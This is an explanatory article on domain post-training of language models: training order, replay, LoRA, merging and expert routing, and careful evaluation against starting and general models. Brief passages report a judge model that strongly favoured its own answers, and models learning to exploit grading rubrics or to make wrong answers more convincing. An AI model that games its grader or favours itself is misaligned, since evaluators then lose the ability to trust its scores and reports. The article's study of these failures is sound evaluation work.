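*RedOne 2.0* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) changed the usual order of training stages for a model that handles posts, searches and translation on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. Training began with reinforcement learning on about 750,000 examples from 75 kinds of task, plus 50,000 general examples. Depending on the task, the reward came from matching the output to an exact answer, scoring it on a standard measure such as translation quality, running the model's code, or checking the format.

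They then looked for tasks on which the model was still weak and used SFT to train it on 1.7 million examples of those tasks, plus 100,000 general examples. A final round of reinforcement learning focused on difficult cases. The table compares different orders of the training stages, all starting from Qwen3-4B.

| Training | General tests | Social network tests | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 69.80 | 51.81 | 38.22 |
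| SFT | 63.65 | 61.10 | 46.00 |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 69.80 | 63.03 | 45.95 |
| Reinforcement learning | 71.25 | 62.27 | 43.35 |
| Reinforcement learning, then SFT | 70.04 | 65.67 | 47.72 |
| Reinforcement learning, SFT, reinforcement learning | 70.80 | 67.57 | 47.67 |

SFT alone lowered the general score by more than 6 points, and reinforcement learning afterwards restored it. Starting with reinforcement learning avoided most of that loss. The fairest comparison is between the two-stage recipes, because the full recipe includes an extra round of training. Reinforcement learning followed by SFT scored 2.6 points higher on the social network tests than the reverse order, with nearly the same general score.

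This order suits tasks that the model can already do some of the time, as Qwen3-4B could. It had gone through post-training before the experiment and scored above 50 on the social network tests.

Training for appeal can also reduce accuracy. When asked to improve a post title that warned travellers not to buy the wrong transport card for Osaka and Kyoto, the finished model wrote a livelier title about pitfalls on a trip to the region but did not mention the card.

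### Replay and low-rank updates

Replay means mixing examples of earlier tasks into the new training data. This adds the gradient from those examples, $g_{\text{old}}$, to each step, so a change that harms the earlier ability raises the training loss. Developers often have to approximate the original data because it is secret.

Dorkin and colleagues trained Llama further on a main mixture in which Estonian made up only 8.6 billion of the 35.7 billion tokens. The rest was English, code, mathematics and text with instructions. The resulting model scored 62.7% on an English version of MMLU, close to the original's 64.9%, while a model trained only on the Estonian text fell to 50.2%. The Estonian-only model was better at translating into Estonian but far worse at translating into English.

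The mixed-data model also did better in Estonian, averaging 69.5 compared with 64.1 for the Estonian-only model, but it was trained on about four times as many tokens. Replay directly protects only the abilities its examples exercise, so English encyclopedia text may do little to preserve refusals.

A KL penalty, as in RLHF, requires no data from earlier training stages. But developers normally compute it on the new prompts, so it may not detect changes in the model's behavior on other prompts. It can also limit changes that the domain requires.

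Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead limits the form of the change. It freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two much smaller matrices, $A$ and $B$:

$$W'=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank $r$ sets the size of $A$ and $B$, and $\alpha$ scales their effect. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, but at rank 8, $A$ and $B$ together have only 65,536. LoRA therefore needs much less memory. If the developer keeps the small matrices separate, removing them restores the original model exactly.

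However, LoRA does not prevent forgetting while its adapters are in use. Zeng and Huang relied mainly on LoRA, and one of their SFT versions still fell from 64.4% to 50.8% on GSM8K. Even a version trained only on GSM8K's own training problems fell to 55.1%. These results and the experiments with 13 trainable numbers suggest that changing few parameters can have a large effect on behaviour. Zeng and Huang add that LoRA may be less effective when a domain requires substantially restructuring what the model knows.

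### Training on the model's own outputs

One possible reason the GSM8K score fell is that the example solutions differed from how Meta's chat model already solved problems. Training on the model's own answers avoids this mismatch. Zhao, Lu and colleagues did this for replay. Their model wrote eight answers to each general prompt, a judge model chose the best, and they used that answer for SFT instead of one from another source.

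Reinforcement learning also uses the model's own attempts. In *RL's Razor* (2025), Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found that it caused less forgetting than SFT when both performed similarly on a new task. Forgetting increased with the KL divergence between the trained and original models on that task. Many models can solve a task, and reinforcement learning tended to find one close to the original, while SFT could end up far from it.

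Harmon and colleagues found no systematic difference between SFT and reinforcement learning in public models. The method could still have an effect, because public models also differ in their data, size and length of training, which could hide it. Harmon and colleagues suspect that the range of subjects in the data matters more than the loss function. A developer can both broaden the data and stay close to the model's own outputs.

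Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Specialized Teachers for Domain Post-Training*, apply on-policy distillation to this problem, with a teacher made from the student's own starting model. The method needs neither general replay data nor an outside teacher, and works as follows:

1. Make a teacher and a student from the same model, and keep a third, frozen copy as a reference.
2. Measure the reference model's loss $\ell_t$ on each token of the domain's example answers, and give more weight to the tokens it finds unlikely.
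3. Train the teacher on these examples, with a penalty for moving away from the reference model.
4. Freeze the teacher and have the student answer the domain's questions itself.
5. At each token of the student's answer, train the student to match the teacher's probabilities.

The weight of each token in step 2 is:

$$w_t=(1-\alpha)+\alpha\,\frac{\ell_t}{\bar\ell}$$

Here $\bar\ell$ is the average loss over the answer, and the researchers set $\alpha$ to 0.5. Suppose an answer has four tokens, three with a loss of 0.1 and one, the dose, with a loss of 3.7. The average is 1, so the dose gets a weight of 2.35 and each of the others gets 0.55. The teacher therefore concentrates on what the original model did not know. Its full loss is:

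$$L_{\text{teacher}}=L_{\text{SFT}}+L_{\text{weighted}}+0.2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

In one finance question, revenue rose from $80 million to $100 million, and the student had to write out how to calculate the percentage increase. It subtracted 80 from 100 and stopped. At that point the original model gave division a probability of 17%, while the teacher gave it 68%, so training could correct the student at the step where it went wrong.

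The researchers tested how well Qwen3-1.7B answers questions about financial reports, answers medical exam questions and identifies legal holdings (courts' rulings on points of law). The general score is the average of the model's scores on MMLU, HellaSwag and the harder part of ARC.

| Domain | Measure | Original model | Direct SFT | Self-specialised teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Domain | 34.2 | 61.5 | 59.5 |
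| Finance | General | 57.8 | 50.4 | 55.2 |
| Medicine | Domain | 63.2 | 75.8 | 74.2 |
| Medicine | General | 58.1 | 51.7 | 56.7 |
| Law | Domain | 69.4 | 82.0 | 80.1 |
| Law | General | 59.3 | 53.5 | 58.4 |

The method scored 2.0 points lower than direct SFT in finance, 1.6 lower in medicine and 1.9 lower in law, but 4.8, 5.0 and 4.9 points higher on the general tests. It kept 85% to 93% of the domain gain. Results were similar with other models of up to 4 billion parameters.

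The gaps of about 5 points held across three training runs, but smaller differences are less certain. The original model's general score should be the same in all three domains, yet it varies by 1.5 points, which is more than the 0.9 points the method seems to lose in law. The general tests also leave out refusals and conversation, so they don't measure whether the method preserves either.

Training took 109 GPU hours, compared with 64 for direct SFT. A stronger KL penalty protected general ability a little more but blocked some domain learning. In finance, raising its coefficient from 0.2 to 1.0 increased the general score from 55.2 to 55.7 but lowered the domain score from 59.5 to 57.6. In a medical example, the stronger penalty kept the teacher so close to the original model that it never learned to prefer the right answer about a drug interaction.

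### Merging weights

Merging combines models that have already gone through training, by doing arithmetic on their weights. The simplest form averages a model's weights before and after training:

$$\alpha\,\theta_{\text{before}}+(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{after}}=\theta_{\text{before}}+(1-\alpha)(\theta_{\text{after}}-\theta_{\text{before}})$$

The right-hand side shows that averaging keeps only part of the change from training. Ideally, that part contains most of the new ability and little of the damage.

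Harmon and colleagues found that merging often fails after extensive training. They measured how much training had changed the weights, relative to the size of the original weights. For the first OpenThinker model the ratio was 1.8%, and merging brought a small overall improvement. For OpenThinker3 it was just over 20%, and the merged model often repeated words or phrases without reaching an answer. For Qwen2.5-Coder it was 87%, and the merged model was worse than either parent in many areas. Developers can calculate this ratio before they try a merge.

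A chat vector adds a change from another model instead. Dorkin and colleagues took the difference between Meta's chat and base models and added it to their Estonian model:

$$\theta'=\theta_{\text{Estonian}}+\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{chat}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

Suppose a weight is 0.50 in Meta's base model, 0.53 in its chat model and 0.46 in the Estonian model. With $\alpha$ equal to 1, the merged weight is 0.46 + 0.03, or 0.49. The method assumes that the changes from chat training and Estonian training still work when added together.

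Merging raised the model's average on Estonian tests from 57.6 to 63.9 and its score for following instructions in Estonian from 51.7 to 61.4. It also restored much of the English reasoning and instruction following that the model had lost. On an Estonian version of TruthfulQA, the score rose only from 35.3 to 37.9, still below the 43.7 of Meta's chat model.

A chat vector requires almost no computation, but the developer needs both the base and chat versions of the same model. With both, the developer can recover the results of Meta's expensive post-training without Meta's data.

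### Training experts separately

Morrison and colleagues started with a 7-billion-parameter chat model and trained separate experts in mathematics, code, tool use and safety, and they avoid averaging most of the weights when combining them. In each layer, they kept the original feed-forward network, which processes each token separately, and trained a second one beside it for the expert's subject. The mathematics and code experts went through mid-training, SFT and RLVR, while the other two needed only SFT.

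The researchers kept the layers shared by all experts frozen during mid-training, then unfroze some of them for SFT and the rest for RLVR. To combine the experts, they put all the feed-forward networks into one model and averaged the shared layers. They then trained a small router on 5% of the SFT data to choose which networks process each token.

| Method | Average over seven areas |
|---|---|
| Original chat model | 31.3 |
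| Averaging separately trained models, with mid-training | 6.5 |
| Averaging separately trained models, without mid-training | 36.9 |
| Training on the new subjects one after another | 45.3 |
| Repeating post-training on all subjects | 47.8 |
| Separate experts | 49.1 |
| Repeating mid-training and post-training on all subjects | 50.5 |

Separate experts came close to matching the results of repeating both stages, and they are easier to update. A developer who adds ten subjects one at a time and retrains on everything each time has to process 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 subjects' worth of data. Training a new expert for each subject requires only 10, plus a little training for the router. However, the finished model needs more memory because it stores five feed-forward networks in every layer.

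Keeping the original network did not preserve every earlier ability. Knowledge scores hardly changed, but the average on two tests of chat and instruction following fell from 48.9 to 38.7. Repeating post-training on all subjects gave a higher average, 43.9. The shared layers had changed, and the router may have sent some chat tokens to the new experts. A hospital that combined experts this way would probably still need some chat or preference training at the end.

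## Judging whether domain training worked

A hospital that has trained a model on pharmacology should compare it with the exact model it started from to find out how much the training helped. To decide whether the trained model is worth using, the hospital should also compare it with the best general model currently available, giving both models the dosing guideline.

The developer should test each model with the prompt that works best for it, because a prompt that suits the trained model may make its starting model do badly for reasons unrelated to medicine. The developer should choose these prompts on practice questions, since choosing them on the test would inflate the scores. The main score should be single-attempt accuracy, because pass@k gives credit for attempts that a nurse would never see.

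### Medical models and their starting models

In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared seven medical language models with the Llama and Mistral models they were built from. For each model on each of 13 sets of medical questions, they tried up to 110 combinations of prompt layout and worked examples and kept the best. They counted a win only if the difference was statistically significant.

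With three worked examples in the prompt, the medical model won 12.1% of the comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%. BioMistral-7B was the only medical model that won more often than it lost both with and without examples, but its scores were fairly poor.

A less careful comparison would have led to the opposite conclusion. Without worked examples, the medical models won 9.4% of the time, but their win rate rose to 70.5% when the researchers gave both models the prompt that suited the medical one and counted any lead as a win.

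*The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2024) extended the earlier study with questions about patients' clinical notes. The medical models won 26.7% of comparisons on these questions and lost 56.7%. The researchers also fine-tuned both models in each pair on practice questions for each test. The medical models then had an average advantage of 1.6% on questions about medical knowledge, but no significant advantage on questions about clinical notes.

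The general models may already have been trained on much of the same material as the medical models. Most of the medical models were trained on papers from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and pretraining collections often include those papers. All these models are now old, and the tests did not include free-text advice.

Newer medical models have done better. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on 30 medical benchmarks. The table shows each model's win rate, or how often it beats the others, on tasks with checkable answers.

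| Starting model | Medical model | Starting model's win rate | Medical model's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | MedGemma 4B | 0.321 | 0.378 |
| Gemma 3 27B | MedGemma 27B | 0.461 | 0.502 |
| Ling Flash 2.0 | AntAngelMed | 0.517 | 0.552 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Baichuan-M2 | 0.500 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking | Baichuan-M3 | 0.603 | 0.598 |

The MedGemma results are the clearest evidence of a benefit. Baichuan-M2's gain may come from reasoning rather than medical training, because it reasons before answering and its starting model does not. Elsewhere, the paper reports win rates of 0.487 for Ling Flash and 0.489 for AntAngelMed, which would mean almost no gain. Baichuan-M3 scored slightly below its starting model here but beat it on open-ended tasks, 0.568 to 0.516. The researchers used the same prompt for every model on a given test, so they did not repeat Jeong and colleagues' main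 precaution.

### Domain models against current general models

General models still lead most broad medical tests. In Warner and colleagues' study, Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the checkable tasks and GPT-5.2 came first on the open-ended ones. Baichuan-M3, the best medical model, came eighth on the checkable tasks and third on the open-ended ones. On *LiveMedBench*, which uses real cases from online medical communities, GPT-5.2 scored 39.2% and Baichuan-M3 25.6%. Retrieval did not close this gap. On cases from January 2026, Baichuan-M3 scored 25.2% with retrieval and GPT-5.2 scored 36.8% without it.

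These results don't show that medical training is useless, because medical and general models also differ in size, age and overall ability, as *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* points out. Medical models can also do well on some tasks. In *PsychiatryBench*, MedGemma's score of 87.4% on multiple-choice questions was among the best, but it did worse than leading general models on treatment plans.

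Two recent studies of finished clinical products reached opposite conclusions. Both included OpenEvidence, a tool that answers doctors' questions and cites medical literature. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes a study from the hospital system NYU Langone in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outperformed OpenEvidence. The researchers used 500 benchmark questions and 100 real clinical questions, and 12 physicians judged the answers to the clinical questions. OpenEvidence's developer objected that the general models might have been trained on the benchmark questions.

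In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026) had 149 physicians compare answers to 620 real questions in their own specialties, without knowing which system wrote each answer. The systems included OpenEvidence, a clinical tool, and three general models with web search: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. For accuracy, the physicians preferred OpenEvidence in 38% to 45% of comparisons with each general model, and many of the rest were ties. Overall, its wins exceeded its losses by 24.7 percentage points.

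The source of the questions may explain part of the disagreement. The NYU researchers, who found that general models won, took their real questions from a hospital's ChatGPT system, while Feng and colleagues took theirs from OpenEvidence's users. OpenEvidence also won on HealthBench questions, but its lead in accuracy shrank to 14.1 points. OpenEvidence ran the survey itself, and only 1.2% of the physicians contacted completed it. Neither study isolates the effect of training, because OpenEvidence is a complete product with its own sources and layout.

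**Law.** Older legal models have fallen far behind newer general ones. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports average scores of 0.373 and 0.448 for two older legal models on a test of Chinese court judgments, compared with 0.747 for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. But the paper's own newly trained model beat Gemini on the legal knowledge part of the test, 0.689 to 0.644. *LegalOne* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter legal model that surpassed much larger general models on several measures, though a trillion-parameter general model had the best overall result.

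Results in finance are also mixed. *Agentar-Fin-R1* (2025) reported that its finance model, with 32 billion parameters, outperformed general reasoning models. But *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026) tested models on finding errors in financial documents, and the finance model DianJin-R1-7B scored 15.8% on a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms. This was better than its starting model, but switching to Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of similar size, would have raised the score much more, to 40.0%.

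*From SEC Filings to Financial Signals* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 models could predict which shares would do best from 45,964 quarterly company reports. As a group, the five finance models did better than the eight general ones for the day the market first reacted, but had no reliable advantage for the following day. General Qwen models produced the best individual results. The study included no leading commercial models.

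A general model released after a project begins can erase the project's advantage. *The LLM Pro Finance Suite* (2025), itself a paper on specialised models, says they often become obsolete soon after a new generation of general models appears. The case for domain training is stronger when a developer needs a small model. According to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications*, the most expensive model that was compared with MedGemma 4B cost 500 times as much to run. A hospital that must keep patient records on its own computers may not be able to use the largest general models.

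### Why accuracy and preference need separate scores

Physicians' judgements of accuracy can depend on the length of an answer. In the study by Feng and colleagues, every system won more often than it lost on accuracy when its answer was longer. GPT-5.5, which came last overall, gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons. Longer answers may have contained fewer mistakes or omissions, but the physicians gave their opinion of accuracy, usually in about two minutes, and did not check answers against a key.

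Judge models add their own errors. Feng and colleagues asked three general models to make the same comparisons as the physicians, then measured how well their rankings of the four systems matched the physicians', from 1 (same order) to −1 (reverse order). Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.47, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.27, and GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers, scored −0.20. The three judges combined scored −0.07. These figures are rough, because with only four systems, swapping two adjacent ones in a ranking changes the score by 0.33. However, the judges generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best.

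A judge does better with specific criteria to check. On 50 cases from *LiveMedBench*, a judge that gave each answer one overall score had a correlation of 0.26 with physicians' scores, compared with 0.54 for a judge that checked a list of criteria. The judge that gave overall scores tended to reward length and miss safety errors. Good formatting can also sway a judge, as it did in Raghavendra and colleagues' experiment. But even with criteria, a model can learn to exploit the rubric, and RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing to people.

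The table shows invented results for a model before and after training on nurses' questions.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct doses | 84% | 76% |
| Share of comparisons won | 35% | 65% |
| Share won when both answers are about the same length | 49% | 51% |
| Average length | 90 words | 240 words |

The first two rows show that nurses like the new answers better but that more of the doses are wrong. A developer who averaged these rows would see the score rise from 59.5 to 70.5 and wrongly conclude that training had worked. The third row suggests that raters mostly liked the extra length. The hospital should keep the original model and try asking it for fuller explanations, because better presentation doesn't make up for more wrong doses.

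### When the model has seen the test

Contamination means test questions, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. The model can then answer from memory, so its score overstates how well it would do on new questions. Comparing a trained model with its starting model does not always reveal contamination, even if the post-training data is clean.

Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026), in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, demonstrated this with Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 base models of up to 4 billion parameters. They continued pretraining two copies of each model on 25 billion tokens. For one copy, they included the test questions and answers from GSM8K and MBPP, a programming test, five times in the first 2 billion tokens. The other copy's training data included none of them. They then gave both copies the same post-training, either SFT or GRPO, on separate practice problems.

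The contaminated models' scores jumped just after they saw the test questions, but their advantage had almost disappeared by the end of pretraining. Post-training brought it back, and contaminated models then scored more than 2 points higher than clean ones in nearly every case, and as much as 4. If such a model improved by 6 points during post-training, 4 of those points might therefore come from leaked questions.

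After SFT, the contaminated models' advantage appeared only on the leaked tests, and it was larger in bigger models. After GRPO, they also did somewhat better on two tests that had not leaked, GSM-Plus and HumanEval. GSM-Plus consists of altered GSM8K problems, so remembering the originals may have helped. That would not explain the gain on HumanEval, a separate programming test. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that the models learned something more general from the leaked examples during reinforcement learning, perhaps including familiarity with the test's prompt.

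The best protection against memorisation is to test on questions written after the model's training data ends. On *LiveMedBench*, 32 of 38 models scored lower on cases that appeared after their cutoff dates than on the full set, and the largest drop was 4 points. Memorisation could explain the drops, but so could outdated knowledge, since supplying current medical information recovered some of the loss. A hospital can write its own new questions and keep them private.

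### How large a difference has to be

Suppose the starting model answers 80% of 500 questions correctly and the trained model answers 83%. If each had answered a separate random sample of questions, the 95% margin of error for the difference would be:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.80\times0.20}{500}+\frac{0.83\times0.17}{500}}\approx 0.048$$

The measured gain is 3 points, give or take 4.8, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a 1.8-point loss to a 7.8-point gain.

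But both models answered the same questions, and most questions are easy for both or hard for both. Only questions on which one model is right and the other wrong affect the difference. Let $b$ be the share that only the trained model gets right and $c$ the share that only the starting model gets right. The margin for paired questions is:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

In every row of the table, the trained model gets 15 more questions right, which is the same 3-point gain.

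| Only the trained model is right | Only the starting model is right | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 1.9 |
| 30 | 15 | 2.6 |
| 60 | 45 | 4.0 |
| 83 | 68 | 4.8 |

In the first two rows, the gain is larger than the margin, so it probably isn't due to chance in the choice of questions. The last row shows what we would expect if the two models' mistakes were unrelated, in which case pairing brings no benefit. Readers can't distinguish these cases if a report gives only the two percentages.

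Jeong and colleagues used pairing in a different way. They drew questions at random from the test, allowing repeats, until they had a set of the original size, then calculated the difference between the two models' scores on that set. They did this 10,000 times and took the range containing the middle 95% of the differences. If the range excluded zero, they counted the difference as significant.

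Kocyigit and Yildirim used the formula for separate samples, which gives a margin of error of 3 to 4 points for most scores on GSM8K's roughly 1,300 test questions. Several of their gaps could therefore individually be due to chance, but the similar pattern across models and tasks is more convincing. Pairing the results by question would probably have narrowed the margins.

None of these margins covers differences between training runs, which can be large, as Yuan's repeated runs showed. Scores can also depend on details of the test, such as the order of the answer options. On one small medical test, Grok 4's score varied by 11 points when Warner and colleagues shuffled the options and by 2 points when they repeated the test in a fixed order. A developer who tries 20 tests should also expect about one to show a significant difference even if training had no effect.

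### What a report should disclose

Developers often leave out the basic comparisons. Jeong and colleagues looked at how the developers of nine medical models, including two that also handle images, had tested them. Six had compared the model with its starting model, two had partly allowed for the choice of prompt, and none had tested whether the gains were statistically significant. *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* (2025) asks developers to document what pretraining covered, which tests the model is known to have seen, and how closely matched general models perform. A credible report should include:

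- the exact starting model, its score, and how the developer chose a prompt for each model
- the score of a current general model with the same documents and tools, and the cost per answer of each
- the training data, any known overlap with the test at any stage, and results on new questions
- accuracy and preference as separate scores, with answer lengths and a check of any judge model against experts
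- the number of questions, how many answers changed in each direction, the margin of error, and the number of training runs and tests tried
- any forgetting of general abilities or safety behaviour
- who chose the questions, who paid for the evaluation, and whether they sell one of the models
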